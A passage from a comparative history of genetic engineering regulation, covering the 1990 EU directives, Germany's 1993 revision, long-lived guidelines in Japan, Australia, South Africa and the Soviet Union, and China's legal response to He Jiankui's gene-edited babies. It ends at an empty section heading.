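In May 1988, eight years after withdrawing its first proposal for a directive, the European Commission proposed two new ones. Von Schwerin and colleagues connect these to the plan for a common market, because separate rules in France, West Germany, Britain and Denmark hindered trade and a European biotechnology industry. Under Denmark's near-ban, for example, a company could not count on selling a modified seed there even if its own government had approved it.

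The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted both directives on 23 April 1990. Directive 90/219 covered modified microorganisms in closed systems, such as laboratories and fermentation tanks. Users had to assess the risks first and notify a national authority before using a building for this work for the first time. After that, small-scale research with low-risk organisms required little more than good records. The directive gave ten litres as a guide to what counted as small, the same volume as the limit NIH had set for certain cultures in 1976. For higher-risk organisms, the authority had to consent before work began in a new facility.

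Directive 90/220 covered the release and sale of modified organisms, including plants and animals. A field trial needed written consent from the country where it would take place. That country had to send a summary to the others, which could comment but could not stop the trial. A company that wanted to sell a product applied in one country. It could then sell the product throughout the Community unless another government objected, in which case the member states and the Commission had to settle the matter together.

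Governments had until October 1991 to comply. A directive lets each government choose the form of its national rules, but the rules must be binding, even on companies without research grants. Countries that had relied on guidelines therefore had to give an authority the legal power to refuse consent.

Britain carried out the directives without a dedicated statute. It covered contained work with new regulations under its 1974 workplace safety law and included releases in a wider environmental Act. France passed its first law on the subject in July 1992. In March 1993 Hans Zacher, the president of the Max Planck Society, complained that only Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain had joined Germany in carrying out the directives. He left out France's new law, but he was right that most of the twelve member states were late.

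### The 1993 revision

German scientists began campaigning to change the Genetic Engineering Act soon after it came into force. The Max Planck Society surveyed its institutes and in April 1992 produced more than 40 pages of complaints about delays and paperwork. It argued that the law was endangering Germany's position in a key technology.

The available figures give this argument little support. Gill counts 1,254 scientific laboratories doing such work in 1990 and 1,929 in 1993. The later figure may include laboratories that had closed, because it adds new applications to the old total, but it gives no sign that the law was stopping research. Only five field trials received approval between 1990 and 1993, but there had been only one before the Act. In a survey for the research ministry, scientists complained less about the law than about a lack of support from industry. Some company researchers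 suspected that their managers were using public hostility as an excuse to cut research that would not soon make money.

The campaign succeeded partly because the government had to reopen the law anyway, after the European Commission complained in 1992 that the Act did not match the directives on several points. Large chemical companies also used newspaper advertisements to call for changes, and the recession after German reunification made voters and politicians more worried about jobs than about the environment.

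Research organisations then had to fight over the details. The health minister, Horst Seehofer, did not answer Zacher's letter criticising the draft, and his ministry sent the society drafts too late for it to comment properly. The society turned instead to the state premiers and to Josef Vosen, the Social Democrats' research spokesman, who helped it obtain several late changes. The revised Act of December 1993 relaxed the procedures for small laboratories and abolished the oral hearing on field trials, so opponents could object only in writing.

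The society called these improvements minor. An official at the research ministry told the society that its part in starting the revision had been "quite decisive", but he was an ally encouraging it to continue. The research organisations probably deserve most of the credit for what the revision did for research, but less for bringing it about. They had stopped trying to restore the guidelines and were bargaining over the terms of a statute.

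### Public pressure and companies' wish for certainty

Protest and industry both helped to bring about the German law, but protest came first. The cabinet asked for a study of compulsory licences in 1986, and the inquiry called for binding rules in January 1987. Gloede and colleagues write that industry and scientists again rejected a law after the inquiry, but later changed their minds because of trouble with permits, the Hesse ruling and the preparation of the European directives. In that passage they misdate the ruling to 1988. It came after companies had decided they wanted a quick law, so it can explain the hurry but not the change of mind. Trouble with permits is a better explanation, at least for Hoechst, because citizens had been delaying its plant for some time.

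Companies' private remarks also suggest that they valued certainty. In November 1990 representatives of Bayer and Hoechst told the research minister that the new Act had given them legal security and that they could manage the extra administration. In public, German industry was then complaining that the law put it at a disadvantage. By 1993, according to Gloede and colleagues, companies were saying that it had brought neither the certainty nor the public acceptance they had hoped for. The private remarks are better evidence of what companies wanted from the law in 1990, though the companies had only a few months' experience of it.

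Biogen had wanted binding rules in Cambridge for a similar reason. In both cases, companies accepted guidelines until local opponents found a way to stop construction. Growing commercial stakes led to a statute in West Germany only when protest put the investment at risk, whereas the condition about industry would predict that the stakes were enough by themselves. This makes it hard to treat industry stakes and mass politics as separate causes there.

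The European directives are a less likely origin for the German law. Gill argues that Germany would have legislated without them, and the dates support this, because the cabinet started work two years before the Commission proposed them. Denmark had also passed its Act by then. The directives mattered more for member states without a mass campaign or a lawsuit like the one against Hoechst. Their governments had to replace guidelines with binding rules because other countries in the common market had already legislated.

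## Countries where guidelines lasted for decades, 1978 to 2003

The European directives of 1990 required member states to replace guidelines with binding rules, but governments elsewhere did not have to. Japan, Australia and South Africa kept guidelines until around the end of the century. The Soviet Union had rules close to the American guidelines until the state collapsed.

In 1976 the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific societies and academies, created the Committee on Genetic Experimentation (COGENE), which surveyed national rules. According to Teichmann, its 1979 figures showed that seventeen countries had guidelines, and twelve of them had modeled theirs on American or British rules. Eight could withhold research money from violators, four relied on voluntary compliance, and only two had rules with legal force. The survey does not account for the other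 three. It also recorded governments' written rules rather than laboratories' actual practice.

The four countries had very different political systems:

| Country | Political system | Start of the arrangement | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Parliamentary democracy with powerful ministries | 1979 | Act of 2003 |
| Australia | Federal democracy | 1975 | Act of 2000, in force from 2001 |
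| South Africa | White minority rule until 1994, then democracy | 1978 or 1979 | Act of 1997, in force from 1999 |
| Soviet Union | One-party state | 1978 | Collapse of the state in 1991 |

### Japan's ministries take over

In Japan, scientists acted first. In 1977 the Science Council of Japan, a state body that represents the country's researchers, said guidelines for recombinant DNA should rest on "independence", "democracy" and "openness to public scrutiny". The council had proposed the same principles for atomic energy in 1954, and parliament wrote them into the atomic energy law in 1955. Teichmann thought the recombinant DNA guidelines might "have some teeth" if officials were as accountable to the public as they had been on other environmental questions.

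Two Japanese government departments issued guidelines in 1979. The education ministry's guidelines covered universities and its own institutes, and the Science and Technology Agency's covered other research. Nagai, Nukaga and colleagues (2009) write in *Self-regulation of recombinant DNA technology in Japan in the 1970s* that molecular biologists and geneticists played a "key role" in establishing the guidelines, in cooperation with officials. They call the result self-regulation but note that historians have written little about it. Without records as detailed as those of the American committee's votes, it is hard to know whether biologists or officials prevailed when they disagreed.

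Ministries were in charge of the later rules. In 1986 the trade ministry issued guidelines for industrial use and the health ministry issued them for making drugs. The agriculture ministry followed in 1989, and the health ministry added guidelines for food in 1992. The trade ministry may have been responding to a new international model, which came from a body of governments rather than from biologists' own networks. Australia's gene technology regulator, OGTR (2025), recounts that the OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries, set up a group of national experts in 1983. In 1986 its member governments adopted a recommendation on using recombinant organisms in industry, farming and the environment.

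Japanese guidelines could influence companies that received no research grants. In *International Aspects*, a profile of Japanese biotechnology policy, Macer (2000) explains that ministries relied on "administrative guidance", which was official advice without the force of a statute. Companies had a strong reason to follow it because the same ministries granted licences and permissions. For example, a drug company that ignored the health ministry's guidelines when making a protein in modified bacteria would risk being refused approval to sell it. An Italian advisory group had proposed a similar approach in the 1970s, barring companies from patenting products of experiments that the authorities had not approved.

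Japan kept this arrangement while it had a large industry. Macer reports that the country produced more than half of the world's antibiotics and that large established companies did most of its biotechnology research. Japan still did not pass a statute until 2003, which suggests that growing industry stakes were not enough to bring one about. Its ministries could already influence companies in other ways, so they had less need for a law.

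Macer reports that many scientists and companies thought the ministries' regulations held back research. By 1994 Japan had carried out 13 field trials of modified organisms, compared with more than 1,000 in the United States. Strict or slow officials may not be the only reason for the difference, because Japanese agricultural biotechnology had developed slowly in general.

The public had little influence on any of this. Macer thought almost no one in Japan would say they had taken part in decisions about promoting biotechnology. He described protest groups as small and divided, with influence mainly when newspapers or television covered them. The Science Council had asked for far more democracy and openness than this in 1977.

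People stayed quiet even though few were satisfied with the rules. In a 1997 telephone survey, 54 per cent took a favourable view of genetic engineering, but only 8 per cent thought existing regulations were enough to protect people from the risks of biotechnology. The health ministry had also given people a reason to doubt it in 1993, when it withdrew a Japanese-made vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella after the media published risk data that the government had withheld. Macer accuses the ministry of protecting Japanese manufacturers by refusing to use a safer American vaccine. The biotechnology guidelines nevertheless lasted another decade. This is evidence that guidelines can survive without public confidence in the officials who issue them, although the survey did not measure trust in scientists.

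### How the Cartagena Protocol brought a law to Japan

Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries was still issuing guidelines in April 2000. Its *Guidelines for Application of Recombinant DNA Organisms* (2000) set out a management system with an operations administrator, a safety manager and a safety committee. A treaty adopted three months earlier would soon make this approach obsolete.

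The treaty was the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a supplement to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity. It deals mainly with international trade in living modified organisms, such as seeds. The importing country must receive notice before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, and it can refuse the shipment on the basis of a risk assessment.

Japan passed a statute to carry out the Protocol. Article 1 of the Government of Japan's *Act on the Conservation and Sustainable Use of Biological Diversity* (2003) gives this as the law's purpose. The Act divides the use of modified organisms into two types:

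- **Type 1** is use without containment, such as growing a crop in a field. The applicant must assess the effects on biological diversity and obtain a minister's approval. The minister must consult experts first.
- **Type 2** is contained use, for example in a laboratory or a fermentation tank. The user must follow the containment measures in ministry ordinances. If the ordinances do not cover the work, a minister must confirm the user's own measures in advance.

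Ministers can order anyone who breaks these rules to correct the problem, and the Act includes penalties. Scientists still advise on Type 1 approvals but do not make the final decision. The Act also changed the official reason for regulating laboratories. The original American rules were mainly meant to protect people from infection, whereas Japan put laboratory containment into a law about wildlife and ecosystems.

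The treaty explains when Japan passed its law better than it explains what the law covers. The Protocol's advance consent procedure does not apply to organisms destined for contained use, and governments may carry out their obligations through "legal, administrative and other measures". Japan could therefore probably have kept guidelines for laboratories and legislated only for imports and releases.

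The Protocol cannot explain why Australia and South Africa gave up guidelines. South Africa passed its Act in 1997, before the Protocol was finalized. Australia passed its Act in 2000 but did not join the Protocol. New Matilda's *Can we make our Gene Technology Act 'ethical'?* (2005) reported that neither Australia nor the United States had signed it.

### Twenty-five years of voluntary rules in Australia

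Three Australians attended the Asilomar conference and carried its approach home: James Pittard of the University of Melbourne, James Peacock of the national research agency CSIRO, and Bruce Holloway of Monash University. That year, the Australian Academy of Science set up a committee to oversee recombinant DNA experiments under voluntary rules. The government replaced it with a monitoring committee in 1981 and then with the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee (GMAC) in 1987. OGTR records that Pittard served on all three, and later on the technical committee that advises the statutory regulator.

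In the late 1970s, a University of Melbourne committee called for the Academy's guidelines to become compulsory. The committee, made up of a philosopher, a lawyer, a zoologist, an environmental designer and a biophysicist, also wanted a regulatory body, official certification of institutions and new legislation. Teichmann reports that many recombinant DNA researchers had already dismissed these ideas. By then, Australia had relaxed its guidelines (in October 1978), and NIH was preparing to do the same.

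The researchers kept voluntary rules for another two decades. An Australian Senate committee's report on the bill of 2000 explains that researchers chose whether to seek GMAC's recommendations and whether to follow them. GMAC had limited ability to audit laboratories, and there was no legal basis for punishing anyone.

Officials believed the system had mostly worked. In a statement carried by SeedQuest, an official who supported the new bill said that researchers had largely followed GMAC's guidelines voluntarily, but that it was "time to move on". Her praise is more credible because she was arguing for a law. However, she was also trying to reassure the public about a project to create genetically modified goats, and GMAC's auditing powers were so weak that violations could easily have gone unnoticed.

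Australian politicians had tried to replace the guidelines well before 2000. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended a law, particularly to control the release of modified organisms outside contained facilities. The national government then discussed the options with the states for three years, but the talks ended in 1995 because the two sides could not agree on a legislative model. For at least part of the 1990s, Australia still had guidelines because its governments could not agree on a law. This weakens any claim that the guidelines lasted because politicians trusted the scientists or because nobody was pressing for change.

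Controversy over food probably helped to restart the effort. By the late 1990s, imported food contained modified ingredients and consumer groups were demanding labels. According to the Parliament of Australia report, the government set up an interim regulator's office in May 1999 to develop the law and work with GMAC. The evidence that the food controversy caused this decision is mostly timing. The proposal for a law was at least seven years old, so the controversy can explain why governments finally agreed but not why they originally wanted a statute.

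The parties disagreed about how strict the law should be. A report from The Age, reposted in GMWatch's *Oz GM deal "a disaster" / Eastern Europe* (2000), describes how the conservative government and the Labor opposition worked together to pass it, with amendments that angered the Greens and the Democrats, a smaller centrist party. Labor said it had forced the government to include the precautionary principle, which generally means that officials need not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. Five years later, New Matilda complained that the Act did not say precisely how the regulator should use this principle.

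*20 Years of Legislation* (2022), an article by clinicians and staff of the regulator, describes how the system changed when the Act came into force on 21 June 2001. An independent Gene Technology Regulator now decides on licences and can enforce them. The national, state and territory governments jointly run the scheme under matching legislation, which solved the problem that had ended the talks in 1995. The regulator can consult one committee on technical questions and another on ethics and community concerns.

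Scientists kept much of their everyday role. Committees at universities and other institutions still review experiments, and the lowest-risk laboratory work needs no licence. Australia's parliament, like the scientists at Asilomar, limited the technical assessment mainly to safety, so the regulator considers risks to people and the environment but not a project's economic or medical benefits.

Hindmarsh's *Edging Towards BioUtopia*, a social history of Australian biotechnology, is more critical of the scientists' long influence. It presents public opposition as a democratic challenge to agendas dominated by political interests. The failed campaign for binding rules in the 1970s fits this interpretation. So does Pittard's presence on every committee, although it could equally show that governments valued his experience.

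### South Africa's SAGENE, before and after 1994

The South African Committee for Genetic Experimentation (SAGENE) began under apartheid, when the law denied most South Africans the vote. Engineering News says that a group of scientists started it in 1978 to advise industry and government, while Biosafety South Africa's *GM Regulatory Milestones for South Africa* gives the date as 1979. The name closely resembles that of COGENE, the international committee founded in 1976, which suggests that the scientists were following an international example. However, the resemblance is weak evidence of where they got the name or what they copied.

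Most of the information about SAGENE comes from people with a position on modified crops. Engineering News reported on a celebration held by AfricaBio, an association of biotechnology interests. Powerbase's *SAGENE* is much more critical, but it repeats a profile by the campaign group GMWatch, so it does not independently confirm that profile. Both sides say that SAGENE produced the early guidelines. According to Powerbase, SAGENE's members also inspected laboratories.

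In 1989 the agriculture department received its first field trial application, for cotton modified to produce an insecticide. SAGENE advised the department, which authorised the trial under a law on agricultural pests. *The regulatory management of GMOs in South Africa* (Jaftha, 2012) confirms that officials used amended pest regulations for such approvals. Jaftha, who chaired the council that later took over these decisions, links SAGENE's creation to the country's entry into agricultural biotechnology around 1990, perhaps thinking of the committee's wider role after the first crop application. The government reconstituted SAGENE in 1992, and *Biosafety Activities in the Southern and Eastern African Community (SEAC)* says that legislation backed its activities.

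SAGENE therefore only partly resembled the American committee of 1976. Scientists wrote the guidelines and judged the risks, but for field trials they advised officials who already had legal authority over pests. Without records of the department rejecting SAGENE's advice, it is hard to tell how independent those officials were.

The government reconstituted the committee again in January 1994, three months before the first election open to all South Africans. GMWatch's *How they fixed South Africa* treats this history as an example of biotechnology interests shaping policy. The outgoing government did settle the committee's legal position before voters had a say, but the timing does not establish why.

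After the election, the new government spent 1995 and 1996 drafting a law, which parliament passed in 1997. The South African Government's *Genetically Modified Organisms Act, 1997* (1997) assigned decisions to an Executive Council. Six of its members had to be officials, one each from the departments responsible for agriculture, science, the environment, health, labour and trade. The Council had to decide by consensus, so in principle any department could block an approval.

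Scientists became advisers to this Council. The Act set up an Advisory Committee of up to ten people, including up to eight experts in relevant sciences. The other two would come from the public sector and know about ecology. The committee's chair also sat on the Council. Inspectors could enter registered laboratories without a warrant, and a first offence could mean up to two years in prison. A user of a modified organism was liable for damage it caused.

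Under democracy, formal control moved from a pest law and an expert committee to a council of officials, with no seats reserved for ordinary citizens or unions. The timing makes the political transition a plausible reason for the Act, but commercial interest was growing in the same years. South African History Online's *South African GMO Act implemented* says the Act came into operation on 1 December 1999, and AfricaBio was celebrating twenty years of modified crops in November 2016, so farmers had begun growing them before the new Council could make its first decision. The new government might have legislated to make a powerful technology accountable to parliament, to give companies a clear route to market, or both.

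### The Soviet rules and the problem of compliance

At the time of Asilomar, the Soviet health ministry said there were no restrictions on recombinant DNA research. By 1978 a commission of the body that coordinated molecular biology across government agencies had drafted provisional guidelines. These were similar to the NIH text but were compulsory for all Soviet genetic engineering. The country's chief sanitary inspector and the national council of trade unions approved them. Anyone who violated them would be "legally answerable", though Teichmann notes that the guidelines did not specify the punishment.

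On paper, the Soviet rules were stronger than the American ones. They covered every laboratory, since the country had no truly private industry, and breaking them could bring legal consequences rather than the loss of a grant. Trade unions had also approved them, as British unions had wanted for the rules in their own country. But the Soviet unions belonged to a system run by the Communist Party, so their approval is weak evidence of what laboratory workers thought.

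The Party's control over scientists' careers made independent judgement difficult. *Dual-Use Science and Bioethics* (Novossiolova, 2015), a study of biotechnology in Russia, describes a list of posts that nobody could fill without a Party committee's consent. The Central Committee's secretariat controlled the appointment of institute directors, and regional committees controlled the appointment of laboratory heads. Directors had wide powers within their institutes once in office. Soviet biologists could therefore draft technical rules, but they did not choose their leaders or decide how much the public would know.

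Secrecy also made outside checking almost impossible. A 1947 decree threatened people who revealed state secrets with eight to twenty years in a labour camp, and it counted unfinished research in every field as secret. Censors reviewed publications for sensitive information. Researchers defended dissertations on sensitive topics before small, selected committees, and these dissertations never became public. An American biologist who suspected a colleague of breaking the NIH rules could speak to a reporter or a member of Congress, but a Soviet biologist who did something similar might be committing a serious crime.

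While these guidelines were in force, the Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons programme, even though it had joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The convention had no inspectors to check whether members obeyed it. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

Many ordinary Soviet laboratories may have followed the recombinant DNA guidelines carefully, if only to protect their own staff, and the weapons programme does not prove otherwise. But foreign scientists had no reliable way to find out. An American technical bulletin published the Soviet guidelines in English in June 1978, so readers could compare them with the American ones, but they still could not check what Soviet laboratories were doing. The rules were also a poor tool for detecting weapons research, because the American guidelines they were modelled on dealt only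 with accidents.

The Soviet Union replaced its provisional rules with a more permanent set in 1989. A commission of the Academy of Sciences wrote them for the health ministry, using the 1978 rules and the 1986 version of the NIH Guidelines as models. Like the earlier rules, they applied to industrial as well as scientific work. Soviet scientists and officials were still copying the American text after more than ten years, but they kept a completely different system of control.

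The Soviet state collapsed two years later, and Russians began to argue more openly about genetic engineering. Down To Earth's *Genetic engineering* (1995) reported that the government was considering a strict law on all genetic experiments, from basic research to modified crops. The proposed law's most prominent supporter was Alexei Yablokov, an environmental scientist who chaired a commission of the national Security Council. Russia passed a law on genetic engineering in 1996. However, Novossiolova argues that Soviet habits of governing science persisted after 1991, so the state's way of controlling laboratories may have continued too.

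### Who benefited from weak protest

Guidelines lasted in all four countries without a large popular movement against recombinant DNA research. This fits the idea that weak mass politics protects scientist-led governance, but only if scientists were actually leading. A government can also use guidelines to keep decisions away from parliament and the courts while its own officials stay in control.

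Disagreements between scientists and other groups are the best evidence for distinguishing these possibilities. In Australia, researchers opposed compulsory rules in the 1970s and did not have to accept them until 2001. Australia is therefore the clearest example of scientists keeping control, although the failed talks with the states helped them during the 1990s. In Japan, biologists helped write the first guidelines, but ministries later kept rules that many researchers disliked. Weak protest there seems to have protected the ministries at least as much as the scientists.

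South Africa's mass movement against apartheid was one of the largest in the world during the 1980s. SAGENE could work quietly because its subject had little place in that struggle and most people affected by its advice had no vote. A lack of protest on one subject, even in a country full of protest, therefore need not mean that people have accepted the experts' authority.

Soviet scientists who objected to the rules, or to the Party's exceptions from them, had no safe way to say so in public, so the lack of visible disagreement is not evidence of anything. Outsiders could see that Soviet biologists had written rules much like those of NIH, but they could not tell whether a biologist could use them to stop an experiment the state wanted.

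## China and the governance of human gene editing, 2015 to the present

China is also a one-party state, and like the Soviet Union it made its genetic engineering rules compulsory, but a ministry issued them, not a scientific body. The State Science and Technology Commission's *Safety Administration Regulation on Genetic Engineering* (1993) covered laboratories, factories and field trials, and divided the work into four safety classes. The head of an institution could approve laboratory experiments in the two lowest classes, but the third needed approval from a central government department and the fourth from a national safety committee. Officials could stop unapproved work, suspend its funding and confiscate profits. The rules relied on physical and biological containment, as the NIH Guidelines did. Like NIH, the commission had two roles. It oversaw safety but, according to China Law &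 Practice's *Genetic Modification in Agriculture* (2001), tended to promote research and development. The regulation excluded in vitro fertilisation and embryo culture, so it was little help when scientists began to edit human embryos two decades later.

### The Washington summit of 2015

Gene editing means changing a chosen DNA sequence inside a living cell, and CRISPR is the best-known method. Edits to a patient's blood cells end with that patient, but a child born from an edited embryo carries the change in every cell and may pass it on. Biologists call this heritable form germline editing. According to a timeline by the Genetic Literacy Project, Chinese researchers in 2015 became the first to use CRISPR on human embryos. They tried to alter a gene linked to a fatal blood disorder. The editing failed in most of the embryos, and the researchers implanted none of them.

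In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined two American academies and Britain's Royal Society in hosting a summit on human gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee, and Paul Berg was a member. Both had signed the 1974 letter that led to the Asilomar conference, which left human genetic engineering off its programme. The committee also included Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, who had defended gene technology in the German debate of 1990, and two scientists from the Chinese Academy, Pei Duanqing and Zhou Qi.

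In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee supported laboratory research on edited embryos, provided that nobody used them to start a pregnancy. It wrote that any clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. Even then, regulators would have to oversee the work. No proposed use met these criteria at the time.

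The condition about consensus went further than anything agreed at Asilomar, because biologists have no special authority to say what a society accepts.

The committee set no penalty for ignoring its recommendations. It acknowledged that each nation had the authority to regulate research in its own territory, and asked the academies to create a permanent international forum. No funder made the summit's recommendations a condition of its grants, as NIH had done with Asilomar's.

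China already had its own ban, but it was weak. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that two ministries issued guidelines in 2003 that allowed scientists to modify human embryos and grow them for up to 14 days, but not to implant them. The guidelines contained no penalties. Standards under a 2001 rule on assisted reproduction also prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. A medical institution that broke this rule faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, or about $4,300. A Chinese scientist who followed the summit's norm was therefore also following Chinese rules, which makes it hard to tell whether the norm or the rules had more influence.

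### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui (He is the surname) was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to protect them from HIV. He gave details at the second international summit on genome editing, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) repeated the 2015 position.

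Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports the findings of the province's investigation. He Jiankui began the project in June 2016, six months after the Washington summit, with a team that included overseas members. Between March 2017 and November 2018 he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Chinese rules barred HIV carriers from assisted reproduction, so he had other people take blood tests in the men's place. Two women became pregnant, one couple withdrew, and the other five couples did not conceive.

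Ethics review should have stopped He Jiankui's project. The 2003 guidelines required hospitals and research institutions to have ethics committees, and a 2016 rule required ethical review of all biomedical research on humans. But the investigators found that He had used a fake review certificate. On this account, no committee had honestly considered the project, so local review had not made a bad decision. A system that depends on researchers to submit their plans offers little protection against forged approvals.

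The official account may understate the responsibility of the institutions around He Jiankui. Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Scientist Who Gene-Edited Babies, Two Medical Researchers* quotes Chen Bingzhong, a former director of the China Institute of Health Education, who said that He Jiankui's university had known about the work for a long time and should answer for it. Chen offered no evidence in the interview. The university dismissed He Jiankui on 21 January 2019, the day the province released its findings, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*.

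Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment, and the Genetic Literacy Project counts 122 who publicly renounced it. The science ministry later barred He Jiankui and his colleagues from receiving public research funds, and the National Health Commission banned them for life from assisted reproduction work. The funding ban was the kind of penalty that had supported the NIH Guidelines, but the threat of losing public funds would probably not have stopped this project, because He Jiankui had raised the money himself.

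### Convicted of practising medicine without a licence

On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) reports that of two colleagues from medical institutes, Zhang Renli received two years and Qin Jinzhou a suspended 18 months. All three pleaded guilty. A third edited baby had been born by the time of the sentencing.

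The three were convicted of illegal medical practice. Two Chinese bioethicists, Lei Ruipeng and Qiu Renzong, explain the reasoning in the Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*. Article 336 of the Criminal Law punished people who carried out medical activities without a licence. The court could treat a clinical trial as a medical activity, and none of the three was a licensed doctor. Breaking the rules on embryo editing was not a crime in itself, so a qualified doctor who had done the same thing might have escaped this charge.

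Lei and Qiu found it "ridiculous" to reduce the scandal to a missing licence. But they praised the court for also listing the defendants' ethical violations, and thought it may have been trying "to fill the legal gap". According to BioEdge's summary, Shao Bowen, a writer for the magazine Sixth Tone, argued that the conviction stretched the law because only the 2003 rules had prohibited the experiment.

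The court heard the case in private, and Lei and Qiu complained that the public knew only what Xinhua had reported. In the reported passages, the judges said the defendants had deliberately violated national regulations and "crossed the bottom line of ethics" in research and medicine. Those passages do not mention the Washington summit.

### From guidelines to criminal law

After the verdict Zhou Qi, who had helped write the 2015 statement, told Xinhua that China should improve its laws and punish violations more severely. German biologists had spent much of 1979 fighting a gene technology law, whereas here one of the norm's own authors was asking for the state to back it with force. The government was already doing so, and by 2026 China had several layers of rules on implanting edited embryos:

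| Rule | What it does about implanting edited embryos | Penalty it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted reproduction measures, 2001 | Standards prohibit genetic manipulation for reproduction | Fine of up to 30,000 yuan |
| Stem cell research guidelines, 2003 | Prohibit implantation | None |
| Civil Code, 2020 | Requires embryo research to follow the law and ethical norms | None in the article on embryo research |
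| Criminal Law amendment, in force 2021 | Makes implantation a crime in serious cases | Up to seven years in prison and a fine |
| Ethical guideline, 2024 | Does not permit clinical research for now | None |
| Clinical research regulation, in force 2026 | Bans trials of prohibited techniques | Fines of 1 million yuan or more; research bans of up to life |

China also tightened its rules on human genetic resources, which are biological samples containing human genes and the data taken from them. A 2019 regulation replaced temporary measures from 1998. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023), a set of implementing rules, covers collecting, storing and using this material and providing it to foreigners. The rules apply to genome data but not to clinical images or protein data. The State Council's revised regulation, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on the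 Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2024), gives the health department authority to approve collections of samples. These rules mainly govern who controls the material, so they would not have prohibited He Jiankui's experiment.

The Civil Code dealt with the subject more directly. According to a timeline in China Daily, legislators added clauses on human genes and embryos in April 2019, five months after the announcement in Hong Kong, and a clause on the public interest that August. The National People's Congress adopted the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* on 28 May 2020. Article 1009 requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and forbids it to endanger health, violate ethical norms or harm the public interest. This put ethics into a national statute, but the article does not specify which ethical norms count or who decides.

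The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed the eleventh amendment to China's criminal law, *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020), on 26 December 2020, and it took effect on 1 March 2021. The amendment added an article that makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The maximum sentence is three years in prison in serious cases, the same term that He Jiankui received, and the range is three to seven years in especially serious cases. The article applies whether or not the offender has a medical licence. It does not cover editing an embryo in a dish, so the limit is pregnancy, as it was in the 2003 guidelines and the 2015 statement.

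An earlier draft of the article would have punished implantation only when it violated state regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations*. The final article omits this condition, so health officials may not be able to make the procedure lawful simply by changing their own rules.

Ethics review also became more centralised. In September 2023, ten bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a military science commission, issued general review measures in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2026, set the strictest requirements.

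If He Jiankui proposed his project under this regulation, he could not lead it, because the principal investigator must be a licensed physician with a senior title. The work would have to take place in a top-grade hospital, where an academic committee and an ethics committee would both review it. The hospital would then have five working days to file the project, with both committees' opinions, with the national health department. The department publishes filed projects, has specialists evaluate them, and must end any that pose major ethical risks. His project should be stopped before then, because the regulation forbids trials of prohibited techniques. A forged certificate would be harder to use, because the hospital itself must send the documents to the government. A researcher could still avoid all these checks by working in secret and filing nothing. Inspectors would then have to rely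 on informants, whom the regulation promises to reward.

### How much the summit's norm mattered

The norm may have failed because nobody could enforce it. He Jiankui started his project within months of the summit and presented the results at the next one. The scientists who had written the norm could only condemn him afterwards. China then created a specific crime and much larger penalties, which suggests that its legislators did not think guidelines and professional disapproval were enough. *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the new crime.

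This reading is right that the norm carried no sanction, but it may overstate the norm's share of the blame. China's own ban also failed, although it came from ministries with power over hospitals. Fraud can defeat even a law with severe penalties. One violation does not show how many researchers obeyed the norm. Other Chinese teams edited human embryos in 2015 and 2017, and there is no report that they tried to start a pregnancy. They may have been following the Chinese ban, or may have thought the technique too unreliable.

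The opposite reading is that the state used the norm as its standard for judging the violation. Scientists and officials agreed almost at once that He Jiankui had done something wrong, without first having to work out a position on germline editing. His use of a forged ethics certificate suggests he knew that a real committee would probably refuse. The court also condemned the ethics of the experiment, even though the charge concerned medical licences.

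The evidence that the summit influenced the trial itself is weak. Prosecutors cited Chinese regulations and ethical principles, and the ban on implantation was already 12 years old when the summit met. The court could have reached the same verdict without the summit.

The evidence is much better for the 2024 guideline, written by the medical ethics branch of a national ethics commission. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引* lists the risks of germline editing in nearly the same order as the 2015 statement. Both begin with inaccurate and incomplete editing, then warn of effects that are hard to predict, changes that would not stay within one country, and permanent "enhancements" that could worsen inequality. The Chinese text calls clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible", as the summit's committee had, and adds that it is not permitted. It also repeats the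 committee's conditions about safety and broad social consensus.

The guideline's references do not include the 2015 statement, but they do include a 2017 report by the American academies and a 2021 framework from the World Health Organization (WHO). The statement's wording may therefore have reached the guideline through later documents, and possibly through people as well. In *Ethical Guideline for Human Genome Editing Research Issued*, Wang (2024) connected the guideline to the WHO's 2021 recommendations and interviewed Zhai Xiaomei, a Chinese member of the WHO's expert committee on genome editing, who said that clinical research might go ahead in future under strict supervision.

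The wording of the scientists' norm therefore reached China, but the state kept the authority to apply it. It is unclear how officials would establish that Chinese society had reached a consensus. Li writes that experts and administrators make most decisions about gene editing, often without the public's involvement. In Li's survey of 1,080 people, awareness of the He Jiankui case ranged from 12 per cent in the least educated group to 44 per cent in the most educated.

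## What the country comparison shows about the conditions for transfer

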